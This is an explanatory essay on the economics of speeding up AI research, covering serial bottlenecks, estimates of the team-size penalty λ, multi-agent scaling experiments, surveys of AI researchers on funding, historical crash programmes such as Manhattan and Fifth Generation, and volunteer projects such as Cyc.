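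Some steps in AI research must happen one after another, both within experiments and between them. In a training run, each adjustment to the model's parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Frontier runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also need the results of one experiment to choose the next. If a round of experiments takes a week, a lab can run 52 rounds a year. More staff and chips let the lab test more ideas in each round, but they don't add rounds.

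A lab also cannot skip the rounds of experiments by testing every possible model at once. If a model had 10 trillion adjustable numbers and each could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

A lab can spend less time waiting if it keeps improving an existing model after its main training run instead of starting a new one, or if it uses more efficient methods so that a run reaches a given level of capability sooner. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

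### Estimates of λ

No published study has measured λ directly at a frontier lab. The largest body of evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who changed what in the code. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) sampled 201 GitHub projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. They divided each project's history into 42-week periods, counted everyone who changed the code in each period, and measured output per person in several ways. For teams with similar patterns of collaboration, they estimated that doubling a team's size cuts the average member's output by 22% to 30%. Total output therefore rises by a factor of 1.4 to 1.56, which implies a λ between 0.49 and 0.64.

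*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the main analysis on ten of the projects, using four different tools to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size with all four tools, but how much it fell depended heavily on what counted as output.

For AI research, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three subfields. The last column of the table shows the effect a tenfold increase in people would have at each λ.

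| Source | Measure of output | λ | Output with 10 times the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gote and colleagues | Several measures of changes to code | 0.49 to 0.64 | 3.1 to 4.4 times |
| *Oops!... I did it again* | Number of changes submitted | 0.46 to 0.54 | 2.9 to 3.5 times |
| *Oops!... I did it again* | Change in the number of functions in the code | 0.05 to 0.10 | 1.1 to 1.3 times |
| Chan and colleagues | Progress in three subfields of AI | 1.40 | 25 times |

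The figure of 1.40 is hard to believe as an effect of the number of researchers alone. Ho and Whitfill counted everyone who had published in the subfield as a researcher, which may be too narrow or too broad. Compute also grew quickly over the same years, and Chan and colleagues warn that some gains attributed to researchers in such estimates may have come from more chips.

Some software studies have also put λ above 1. Sornette and colleagues reported that output grew faster than the team in 104 of 164 GitHub projects, while Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite in all 58 of theirs. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) defended the claim of faster growth but argued that it holds only up to about 30 to 50 developers. Scholtes and colleagues had deliberately chosen larger projects.

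Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, repeated both analyses and found that differences in method affected the results more than the choice of projects did. Sornette's team had apparently dropped every estimate that was not statistically significant, which removed the slopes close to zero and raised the average. Scholtes's results depended strongly on the first few days of each project. Other studies they review find that output per person rises with team size in teams of fewer than about 20, and two broad literature reviews report a slight to moderate loss from larger teams overall. A new project with three people may well gain from doubling its team, but this is weak evidence about a lab that already employs thousands.

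A λ of about 0.5 is therefore a reasonable guess for large software teams, but it may not apply to AI labs. Open-source teams include many people who contribute once and leave. They lower the average without slowing anyone else down, so λ may be higher for full-time staff. But it may be lower for research, because a discovery may depend on a chain of results, while programmers can often write different parts of a program at the same time. In Gote and colleagues' data, team size explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person, which varied by a factor of around 10,000 among small teams, so the choice of people and projects probably matters far more than headcount.

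### Ten times as fast or ten times as many

Redwood Research distinguishes serial labour acceleration, in which the same staff work faster, from parallel labour acceleration, in which the company adds staff. It considers a given increase in staff much less useful than the same increase in speed, even assuming that the new staff have the same mix of skills as the existing staff and know the company equally well, so nobody has to train them.

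If ten people become ten times faster, the number of pairs who may need to talk stays at 45. Each person sees the result of one idea before choosing the next, and ten successive thoughts take as long as one did before. If the lab instead hires 90 more people at the original speed, it has 4,950 pairs and more duplicated work, and a sequence of thoughts takes as long as it did before the hiring.

If the exponent on labour is 0.55, Redwood Research's figure, and compute stays fixed, staff who work ten times as fast make algorithmic research 3.5 times as fast. Ten times as many staff make it only 1.9 times as fast if λ is 0.5 and applies to headcount but not to working speed. To match the faster staff, the lab would need 100 times as many people if λ is 0.5, or 27 times as many if λ is 0.7.

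Faster staff still have to wait for computer runs to finish. Suppose 20% of a project's time goes to runs that nobody can shorten, 20% to thinking that must be done in sequence, and 60% to work that people can divide. Ten times as many staff would make the project 2.2 times faster, because only the divisible work shrinks. If the same staff instead worked ten times faster, the thinking would also shrink, and the project would go 3.6 times faster.

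*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) explores the value of speed with three imaginary companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
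| Quality of staff | Today's median at a frontier lab | A typical mix after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. If having so little time and so few people would severely limit SlowCorp, then having far more of both should help AutomatedCorp enormously. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make algorithmic progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

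With 200,000 staff, SlowCorp would have about as many working hours in its week as NormalCorp has in its year. Few people would expect it to achieve as much, because no idea could go through more than a few rounds of testing in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland include a steep parallelisation penalty, using assumed rather than measured values of λ: 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000. With these values, the 196,000 people who join in the second step help only about as much as the 3,200 who join in the first.

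Losing time and staff could hurt a lab more than gaining them would help, if people and compute are complements and labs have already balanced the two. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt this because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of people. A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* replies that the limit may be how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run, not raw compute. If so, a lab whose staff think 50 times faster might spend most of the extra time waiting for results.

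A human lab mostly can't choose faster researchers over more researchers because, as Greenblatt and Lifland note, AI companies effectively can't pay more to get faster employees. A large budget can give researchers better tools and relieve them of routine work, but most of it can only go toward hiring more people.

### The ability to divide research as an input

The standard model treats λ as a constant, so a large enough staff can reach any speed. With λ at 0.5, a staff a million times larger would do a year's research in less than nine hours. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, finds this implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

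Trammell therefore adds another input to the model and calls it parallelisation technology. It covers everything that lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. A simulator that lets the factory's engineers test many changes at once is one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. Useful research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

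effective research effort = min(researchers and equipment available, amount that current methods can coordinate)

Unlimited money can quickly increase the number of researchers. Once there are more researchers than the work can be usefully divided among, hiring more adds nothing until there are better ways to divide the work. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, but that this could change once AI does the research and the number of researchers can grow extremely fast.

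The model's main use is to predict what happens if AI researchers develop better AI, which in turn supplies more and better researchers. Trammell considers three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it never holds research back, and the standard model's predictions stand.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still keeps accelerating, but less quickly.
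- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not go on rising.

Two bottlenecks determine how much research can happen at once. One is the serial depth of experiments. Some steps must run one after another, and only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten the time they take. The other is how well researchers can coordinate their thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results, spread out over the promising directions and combine what they find. Finding ways to coordinate more of them is itself a research problem with the same bottlenecks.

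Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy starts with everything the others know, and it can read their code and experiment logs without years of education. This could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together, but there would still be a limit. Copies of one model also currently think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

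Trammell proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of the small language model NanoGPT more efficient. Comparing their progress over a fixed period would help separate the parallelisation penalty from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much the limit changes.

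In *Agensh* (2026), one of several recent experiments that resemble this proposal, AI agents had six hours to recreate the document converter Pandoc. One agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024 agents. Eight agents first reached 30% at the 90-minute check, and 128 agents first reached it at the 30-minute check. Using 16 times as many agents therefore made the work about three times as fast, which implies a λ of roughly 0.4, though the checks were too far apart for a precise figure.

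Recreating known software is probably easier to divide than research. The closest match to Trammell's proposal is a test in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), in which agents tried to improve the training of nanochat, another small language model. Four parallel agents did no better than one, although they did help on three other tasks. *AutoScientists* (2026) recommends running only as many agents as it takes to keep the available experiment compute in use.

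In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for each of 12 tasks, ranging from formal proofs to code for graphics chips. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Picking the best result this way requires an automatic way to score every result, which much research lacks.

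On one task in the same experiments, adding agents helped more than adding time. Agents averaged 52.0 points after 6 hours and only 52.7 after 12, while pairing them to share notes for 6 hours raised the average by 5.4 points. The agents had largely stopped making progress, so extra time was of little use. Faster staff likewise help only if they still have good ideas to pursue.

How the agents work together also matters, as Trammell's model assumes. Wang and colleagues found that teams did worse when a manager agent assigned the work. *AReaL-RSI* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents that shared results and had specialised roles wrote code for graphics chips that ran with 2% to 28% less delay than code from agents working separately.

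The largest known team is far bigger than any in these tests. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using about ten thousand agents working at the same time. OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another. They did not try the problem with a single agent, so it is unclear how many of the ten thousand they needed.

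## Whether money can buy missing ideas: expert opinion and past crash programmes

Hiring more people speeds up a project when the tasks are known. AGI may also depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, which a funder cannot assign as tasks. In 2009, most specialists surveyed at an AGI conference doubted that a massive increase in funding would have a big payoff, and many thought that progress depended on such ideas instead. The field has since received more money than the survey asked them to imagine, so it is now possible to check their reasons.

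### What AGI specialists expected from $100 billion

The 21 participants were attending AGI-09, a conference in Washington in March 2009. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students, and most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations. Goertzel and colleagues asked them when AI would reach four milestones:

- hold a conversation well enough to pass as a person (the Turing test)
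- solve problems as well as a child in the third grade
- do scientific work worthy of a Nobel Prize
- go beyond the human level

For the Turing test, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When participants were asked to assume that AGI research received $100 billion a year, their dates moved by only a few years. Some of the forms said $1 billion by mistake, according to *AGI-09 Survey* (2014), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI. The effect is small given that $100 billion a year would have paid for 20,000 projects at once of the size Goertzel himself hoped to fund, at $25 million over five years, in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010).

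Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and able researchers, and that a huge budget would not produce these breakthroughs. One argued that AGI would depend on tools that people build with earlier tools, and that each generation takes time to mature even in a crash programme. Several thought massive funding would slow the field down, because scholars would turn to making money and to administration. Another expected such funding to corrupt the field in the long run and suppress dissenting views.

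The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that participants were especially sceptical about money that went to only a few approaches. Several preferred modest grants for many groups. Most favoured designs that combine several techniques. No one technique had strong support, though probability theory did best, so the group could not have told a funder which single approach to choose. Neural networks, which all current frontier models use, were on the list, but a funder who consulted this group in 2009 would have had no particular reason to favour them.

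Goertzel and colleagues considered the participants' doubts sincere because the participants would have gained most from a larger budget. That may be too generous, since someone with an unusual approach could reasonably fear that $100 billion would go to better-known rivals, and many participants did expect funders to choose badly.

### What machine-learning researchers thought

AI Impacts later surveyed a larger and more conventional group for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Each received a random selection of questions, some of which asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with less of one input. The funding question began, "Imagine that over the past decade, AI research had half as much funding", and gave the example of a lab with $10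 million a year instead of $20 million.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as many researchers, of the same quality | 25% |
| Half the funding | 35% |
| Half the effort on training datasets | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 60% |

These researchers thought money had mattered a good deal, and that cheap hardware had mattered more than the number of people. But their answers are hard to reconcile. A lab with half the money can afford only about half the researchers, chips and dataset work, so halving the funding should reduce progress at least as much as halving the work on datasets alone. The medians come from different people, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

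The hardware answer of 60% is also oddly high. On a logarithmic scale, a 5-fold fall in cost is a little more than half of a 20-fold fall. If capability rises by the same amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, the slower fall should reduce progress by at most 46%, even if cheaper hardware was responsible for all of it. The 60% figure makes sense only if something else, such as investors' interest, depended on hardware becoming cheap enough.

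The standard model of research implies a much smaller loss from halving the funding than the respondents' 35%. If research effort triples every year and the return to research is 1, as recent figures for frontier AI suggest, a field with half the effort every year would run about seven and a half months behind. Over ten years, that is about 6% less progress. This estimate depends on the poorer field growing just as fast. Respondents may have thought that it would have fewer early successes and therefore attract less money later.

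*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a larger round of the survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers. Cheaper computing again ranked as the most important input. Algorithms, which had tied for second a year earlier, were now at the bottom, along with researcher effort. Unusually many respondents answered 0% or 100%, so some had probably misunderstood the question. The ranking is therefore weak evidence, though both surveys suggest that researchers thought all five inputs had contributed substantially.

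Researchers answer differently when asked about their own work. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more AI researchers named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a priority if they had more funding, and as a limit on which projects they took on. Academics and industry researchers reported similar use of hardware, so few can have been running experiments near the frontier, where compute is scarcest. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked experts what unlimited compute would do, and most expected it to speed up progress by at least half.

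### What happened when the money came

Spending has now passed the sum the AGI-09 participants considered. The largest cloud companies are investing about $800 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026. At recent rates, OpenAI and Anthropic alone spend about $90 billion a year on computing, although part of that goes to serving customers.

Progress has also been faster than the participants expected, though they may still have been right about money. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to play a particular kind of person. The judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. This test was easier than the one the AGI-09 organisers had in mind, as they told participants who asked to assume an hour-long conversation. Still, the result came 15 years before the median date for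 even odds. It also took far less than the imagined budget, since OpenAI had spent only about $5 billion on research computing in 2024.

On one reading, spending drove the progress of these years. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) combined measures of computing hardware and human intellectual work and found that growth in computing was the dominant factor, though its role was more nuanced than people usually assume. That finding concerns Moore's law, the long-run improvement of chips, which came mostly from companies selling to customers outside AI. A dollar buys perhaps 1.3 times as much compute each year, while training compute grew four to five times a year, so most of the growth in training runs must have come from higher AI spending.

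The other reading is that money became useful only after researchers had found a method that improves with scale. The order of events supports this, because the big investments came after the discoveries. Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the image-recognition network that revived interest in neural networks in 2012, and trained it on two gaming cards in about six days. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in 2017 and trained their largest model on eight chips in three and a half days. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's errors fall predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI a few months after GPT-2 and a reported $10 billion after ChatGPT.

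A rough calculation shows how much depended on the method. In 2009, a $400 graphics card, Nvidia's GTX 285, could do about 7 × 10^11 operations per second. At 30% of that speed, it would have done about 6.6 × 10^18 in a year. OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10^23 to train GPT-3 in 2020:

3.1 × 10^23 / 6.6 × 10^18 = about 47,000 cards for a year

The cards would have cost about $19 million. They had little memory and slow connections, so the total cost might have been 50 times higher, but even that is only about 1% of $100 billion.

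By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, methods developed after 2009, chiefly the Transformer, cut the computation needed at roughly this scale by a factor of more than 20,000. With 2009 methods, the cards alone would have cost about $380 billion, though this estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even so, a rich funder who already knew about the Transformer could probably have had something like GPT-3 a decade early, while one who only bought more of what existed would have got very little.

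This favours the second reading for the years up to about 2020, although finding out that a method scales also costs money, because somebody has to train models of many sizes. A funder in 2009 could have paid hundreds of teams to try network designs on much larger machines than universities had, and one of them might have found the Transformer, or something as good, before 2017. Several AGI-09 participants recommended something similar, although they had modest sums in mind.

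### Five crash programmes

Governments have often tried to force technical advances with large, urgent programmes. The results have depended heavily on how much scientists knew at the start.

| Programme | Aim | Years | Cost | Known at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (US) | An atomic bomb | 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | Uranium atoms split and release energy | Test in July 1945, two bombs used in August |
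| Apollo (US) | People on the Moon and safely back | 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | Rockets could carry people into space | First of six landings in July 1969 |
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Computers that reason and use ordinary language | 1982–92 | About $400 million | Logic programs worked on small problems | Working prototypes that few people wanted |
| Strategic Computing (US) | Machine intelligence for the military | 1983–93 | About $1 billion | Programs built from expert rules worked in narrow fields | Useful parts but no general machine intelligence |
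| Human Brain Project (EU) | A simulation of the human brain | 2013–23 | €607 million | Much about single cells, little about how they produce thought | No whole-brain simulation, but shared research tools |

The Congressional Research Service calculated in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) that Manhattan and Apollo each cost 0.4% of national income in their most expensive year. The 0.8% that Berg and Ho used for their imagined AI project covers all of NASA's spending at the time.

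When President Roosevelt tentatively approved the atomic bomb in January 1942, physicists had known about nuclear fission for three years, and British calculations suggested that a few kilograms of the right kind of uranium would be enough for a weapon. Nobody knew the best way to make the fuel, so the Manhattan Project built uranium plants in Tennessee and plutonium plants in Washington state at the same time. In 1944, scientists at its Los Alamos laboratory found that their simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium from reactors. They reorganised the laboratory around a harder design and tested it a year later.

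The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was 15 times that. By February 1944, the leaders of Congress had given the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", without knowing what they were paying for. A project with a fixed budget would have had to choose one fuel early and might have chosen wrongly. Nearly unlimited funding sped up a programme that still had difficult research to do, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it.

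Apollo's engineers also had many problems to solve, but they could calculate from known physics how fast a spacecraft must travel to reach the Moon and how much fuel that takes. The most expensive item was the Saturn V rocket, at $6.4 billion.

American energy research is a useful comparison because it did not obviously lack money. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government raised spending to an average of $7 billion a year in 2008 prices between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's annual average. Over 35 years it spent $118 billion, more than on Apollo, but most observers consider the results less successful. The Congressional Research Service points to the sometimes conflicting goals of making energy cheap, clean and available from several sources. Private buyers also had to want the result, whereas the government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. The Synthetic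 Fuels Corporation, set up to fund large plants that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986, partly because oil had become cheap again.

### The programmes that aimed at intelligence

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a clear plan, but it depended on an unproven idea about how intelligence works. Its researchers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. They built special computers to do this with many processors at once, and hoped that the machines would eventually translate, converse and understand pictures. By the time the machines were built, ordinary computers had become so fast that there was little reason to buy special ones, and the rules had not led to anything like general intelligence. When the ten-year project ended, the Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, as Pollack (1992)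 reported in the New York Times article *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation*.

The American defence research agency DARPA began Strategic Computing partly in response. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*. DARPA funded faster chips, new kinds of computer and AI software at the same time, and chose three applications that would need them: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. Its planners expected to integrate the parts on a timetable. The hardware improved much as they had hoped, but the software did not, and DARPA shifted its focus towards high-performance computing. But a planning program that grew out of DARPA's AI research helped the army move equipment to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991, and DARPA officials said that it had repaid their whole investment in AI.

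Strategic Computing even supported work on neural networks, the method that later succeeded. At Carnegie Mellon University, Pomerleau (1989) trained a neural network to steer a van, built largely with the programme's money, using images of the road. The network had 29 units in its middle layer. Nobody then had a good reason to believe that networks millions of times larger would also learn to write and program, and the computers of the time could not have trained them.

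When the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Human Brain Project, he promised to simulate the human brain down to its cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists doubted from the start that this could be done, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project was supposed to get €1 billion but received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU. The money arrived in four phases, and laboratories competed for grants in each. The critics were right about the whole-brain simulation, according to Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own*.

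A programme that misses its goal can still produce good science and useful tools, but these are a poor substitute for AGI to somebody who wants it soon. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 3,137 publications, including more than 2,200 journal articles, from laboratories in 19 countries. The project also created EBRAINS, a set of shared computing tools and data for brain research. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* says that independent experts concluded the project had significantly advanced neuroscience. EBRAINS has an interest in that verdict, but the tools exist and researchers use them.

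Five cases cannot prove much, and the three programmes on intelligence may have failed because they were too small. Adjusted for inflation, each cost less than a tenth as much as the Manhattan Project. Size seems an unlikely explanation for the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing failures, because ten times the money would have bought more rules and more machines to run them, and neither was what the projects lacked. It is a more plausible explanation for brain simulation, where much of the difficulty lies in collecting data about billions of cells.

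In 2009, AGI research resembled the Fifth Generation project because it had several methods that worked on small problems but no evidence that any of them would lead to general intelligence. It now looks more like Apollo in one respect, because labs have a method that has kept improving as they spend more on it. But Apollo's engineers could calculate how large a rocket they needed, whereas no lab can calculate how much compute AGI will take or show that the present method will achieve it. AGI research also has some of the difficulties of energy research, since people disagree about the goal and private customers pay part of the cost.

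### The price of finishing sooner

Even a team that knows what to build has to pay extra for speed. The economist F. M. Scherer gave three reasons in the 1960s. A hurried team tries several approaches at once, so it pays for some that turn out to be unnecessary. It starts later steps before finishing earlier ones, and then has to redo part of the work. It also adds people to each task, and these extra people achieve less on average than the first ones did.

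Economists summarise the trade-off with a single exponent, k:

cost is proportional to 1/time^k

Graves's 1989 review, *The Time-Cost Tradeoff in Research and Development*, found that finishing a project 1% sooner typically costs 1% to 2% more, which puts k between 1 and 2. In Putnam's 1970s model of software development, k is 4, so finishing a program of a given size 1% sooner takes about 4% more work.

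If n times as many people work n^λ times as fast, a project takes 1/n^λ of the time and costs n × 1/n^λ times as much. Eliminating n gives the exponent, k = 1/λ − 1.

| k | Cost of halving the time | Time needed with 10 times the budget | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 times | 32% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 16 times | 56% | 0.2 |

The open-source software data suggested a λ of about 0.5, at the favourable end of this range. With a k of 1, a lab could use a hundred times the staff to finish a ten-year project in one year, for ten times the price. That is implausible, because real projects have a minimum duration and the formula doesn't include one. Boehm (1981), in *Software Engineering Economics*, found that hardly any software projects finish in less than three quarters of their normal time, however much they spend. His limit applies to ordinary projects with sensible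 schedules. A lab that has been short of staff or chips can gain more, because its normal schedule is slower than it needs to be.

The estimates also come from projects with a known product at the end. When the team first has to discover what will work, the expected time depends mostly on how many different things it can try. Suppose each approach takes a year to test, costs $1 billion and has a 20% chance of success. A funder who tries them one after another will need five years and $5 billion on average. With ten at once, the funder spends $10 billion and has an 89% chance of success within a year:

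1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89

Doubling the money therefore usually saves about four years, but only if the ten approaches fail for different reasons. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 20% however much the funder spends.

### Whether AI still lacks key ideas

Several prominent researchers think AI is now short of ideas, with most of the money going into large language models. Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI had a period of research from 2012 to 2020 and a period of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He argued that scaling gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, so they all did the same thing, and that there are now more AI companies than ideas. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would not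 transform the models, because they still generalise far worse than people do, and that the field has to go back to research.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), does not object to spending on compute, but he thinks companies are using it on a method that will not learn the right things. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which supporters of scaling often quote, argues that general methods that use more computing have always beaten methods built on human knowledge. Yet in September 2025 he called language models a dead end, arguing that they learn to imitate what people have written, whereas an intelligent agent has goals and keeps learning from the results of its own actions.

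François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to test whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, blames the money most directly. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because its success led the leading labs to stop publishing their best research and drew attention and funding away from everything else. Some AGI-09 participants had predicted that massive funding would have this effect.

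The models have kept improving. In December 2024, six months after Chollet's remark, OpenAI's o3 used enormous inference compute to score 88% on his original puzzles, and Chollet called it a real breakthrough. METR's finding that task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months in late 2026, a year after Sutskever's interview, is also strong evidence against the idea that progress along the present route has stalled. It is weaker evidence against Sutton's view, because a model can complete a long programming task without being able to learn a job over several months, as a new employee does.

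One reply to the critics is that a large enough fund does not have to choose among approaches. The roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 would pay for 50 alternative approaches at $1 billion each. First tests have often cost far less, as with AlexNet and the Transformer. The money is also less concentrated than the critics fear. Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion in 2024 without a product, from investors who knew that Sutskever meant to pursue his own research. Commercial labs still have a reason to put most of their money into the method that already earns revenue. A funder who never needs a return could ignore that reason, which may be the main advantage of unlimited funding.

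The hard part is finding 50 approaches worth funding. If Sutskever is right that companies outnumber ideas, the fund would soon be paying for variations on the same few. It would also have to decide when to give up on an approach. Pomerleau's small network in 1989 gave no indication of what much larger ones would do, and a panel of experts might well have stopped funding it.

Another reply is that ideas come from experiments, so a lab that can run more experiments will have more ideas. The best example is training models to reason at length by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This would probably have failed with GPT-2, so researchers needed a large and expensive model to see that it worked. To that extent, the critics distinguish too sharply between scaling and research.

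The ARC Prize, a 2024 contest that Chollet helped to organise, allows a small comparison between the two ways of spending. It offered more than $1 million for new ideas and strictly limited how much compute each entry could use. The contest produced several new methods, and the best score on its hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during the year, but nobody reached the 85% needed for the main prize. OpenAI scored its 88% within weeks of the contest's end, on a different set of hidden puzzles and with far more compute than the rules allowed. It got further than the contestants with a model that combined a fairly new idea and a great deal of money.

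## Large AI projects that depend on volunteers

Few AGI projects have had anything close to OpenAI's funding. In a survey of AGI projects, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) found that the largest had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Projects that can't afford salaries can recruit volunteers, and a few projects have attracted more than a thousand. But volunteers have little time each week, often leave after a few months, and mostly choose their own tasks.

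### A thousand volunteers in full-time terms

If 1,000 volunteers each give three hours a week, the project gets 3,000 hours a week, as much as 75 people working 40 hours each. Some of that time produces nothing usable. Suppose the average volunteer stays for six months, giving 78 hours in total. The other figures in this table are also invented, but they are not extreme.

| Use of a volunteer's time | Hours | Hours left | Full-time equivalent of 1,000 volunteers |
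|---|---|---|---|
| All the time given | | 78 | 75 |
| Reading messages, half an hour a week | 13 | 65 | 62.5 |
| Learning the project at the start | 20 | 45 | 43 |
| Teaching a newcomer | 5 | 40 | 38 |
| Reviewing others' work, 20 minutes for each hour of it | 10 | 30 | 29 |

Paid staff also read messages and train newcomers, but half an hour of reading a week takes a sixth of a volunteer's working time and about 1% of an employee's. If volunteers stayed for two years on average, the same 1,000 would be worth about 42 full-time workers, but if they stayed for three months, they would be worth only about 11. A project that loses people that quickly would gain more from keeping its current volunteers than from recruiting more.

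Part-time work is also slow. A piece of research that needs 120 hours of one person's time takes an employee three weeks and a volunteer 40 weeks, so the average volunteer in this example would leave before finishing it. The project therefore has to divide the work into small pieces, which is easier for some kinds of work than others.

### Writing down common sense

The 1,000 volunteers, equivalent to 29 full-time workers, would need about 69 years to match the labour that went into Cyc, the largest attempt to build AI by writing down knowledge. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in Austin, Texas, in 1984. He thought programs failed because they lacked facts that people usually find too obvious to write down, such as the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. His paid staff wrote these facts as formulas in logic, which a program could combine to reach new conclusions. Lenat expected that Cyc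 would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading.

In the mid-1980s, Douglas Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take about 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, the project had used about 2,000 person-years and $200 million and had collected some 30 million statements, according to Yuxi Liu's history of Cyc (2025). Cyc had some commercial uses, such as helping researchers at the Cleveland Clinic find suitable patients in its records. But it never learned to read well enough to take over the work of adding knowledge from its staff.

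Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999, used volunteers to do a cheaper version of Cyc's work. It asked visitors to its website to type in everyday facts as ordinary sentences, and more than 15,000 people contributed over a million statements in English. The task suited volunteers because each sentence took seconds to write and did not depend on the others. Cyc's formulas had to fit together, so the project needed trained people who stayed for years. Lenat could pay for that consistency, but his method still did not lead to general intelligence.

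### Mahoney's quadrillion dollars

In 2008 Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his work on data compression, proposed a way to collect human knowledge without hiring staff, using a network of specialised programs running on computers that belonged to many different people. A user would write a message without naming a recipient, and the programs would pass it along, signed and dated, until it reached a program or person with knowledge of the subject. Each program would store the messages it received from its neighbours and use them to learn what each neighbour specialised in, so that it could decide where to send later messages.

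In a simpler network, every computer could forward each message to two others at random. The number of copies would double at each step, so a message could reach a billion computers in little more than 30 steps. But in a large network no computer could process everyone's messages, so the programs would have to specialise.

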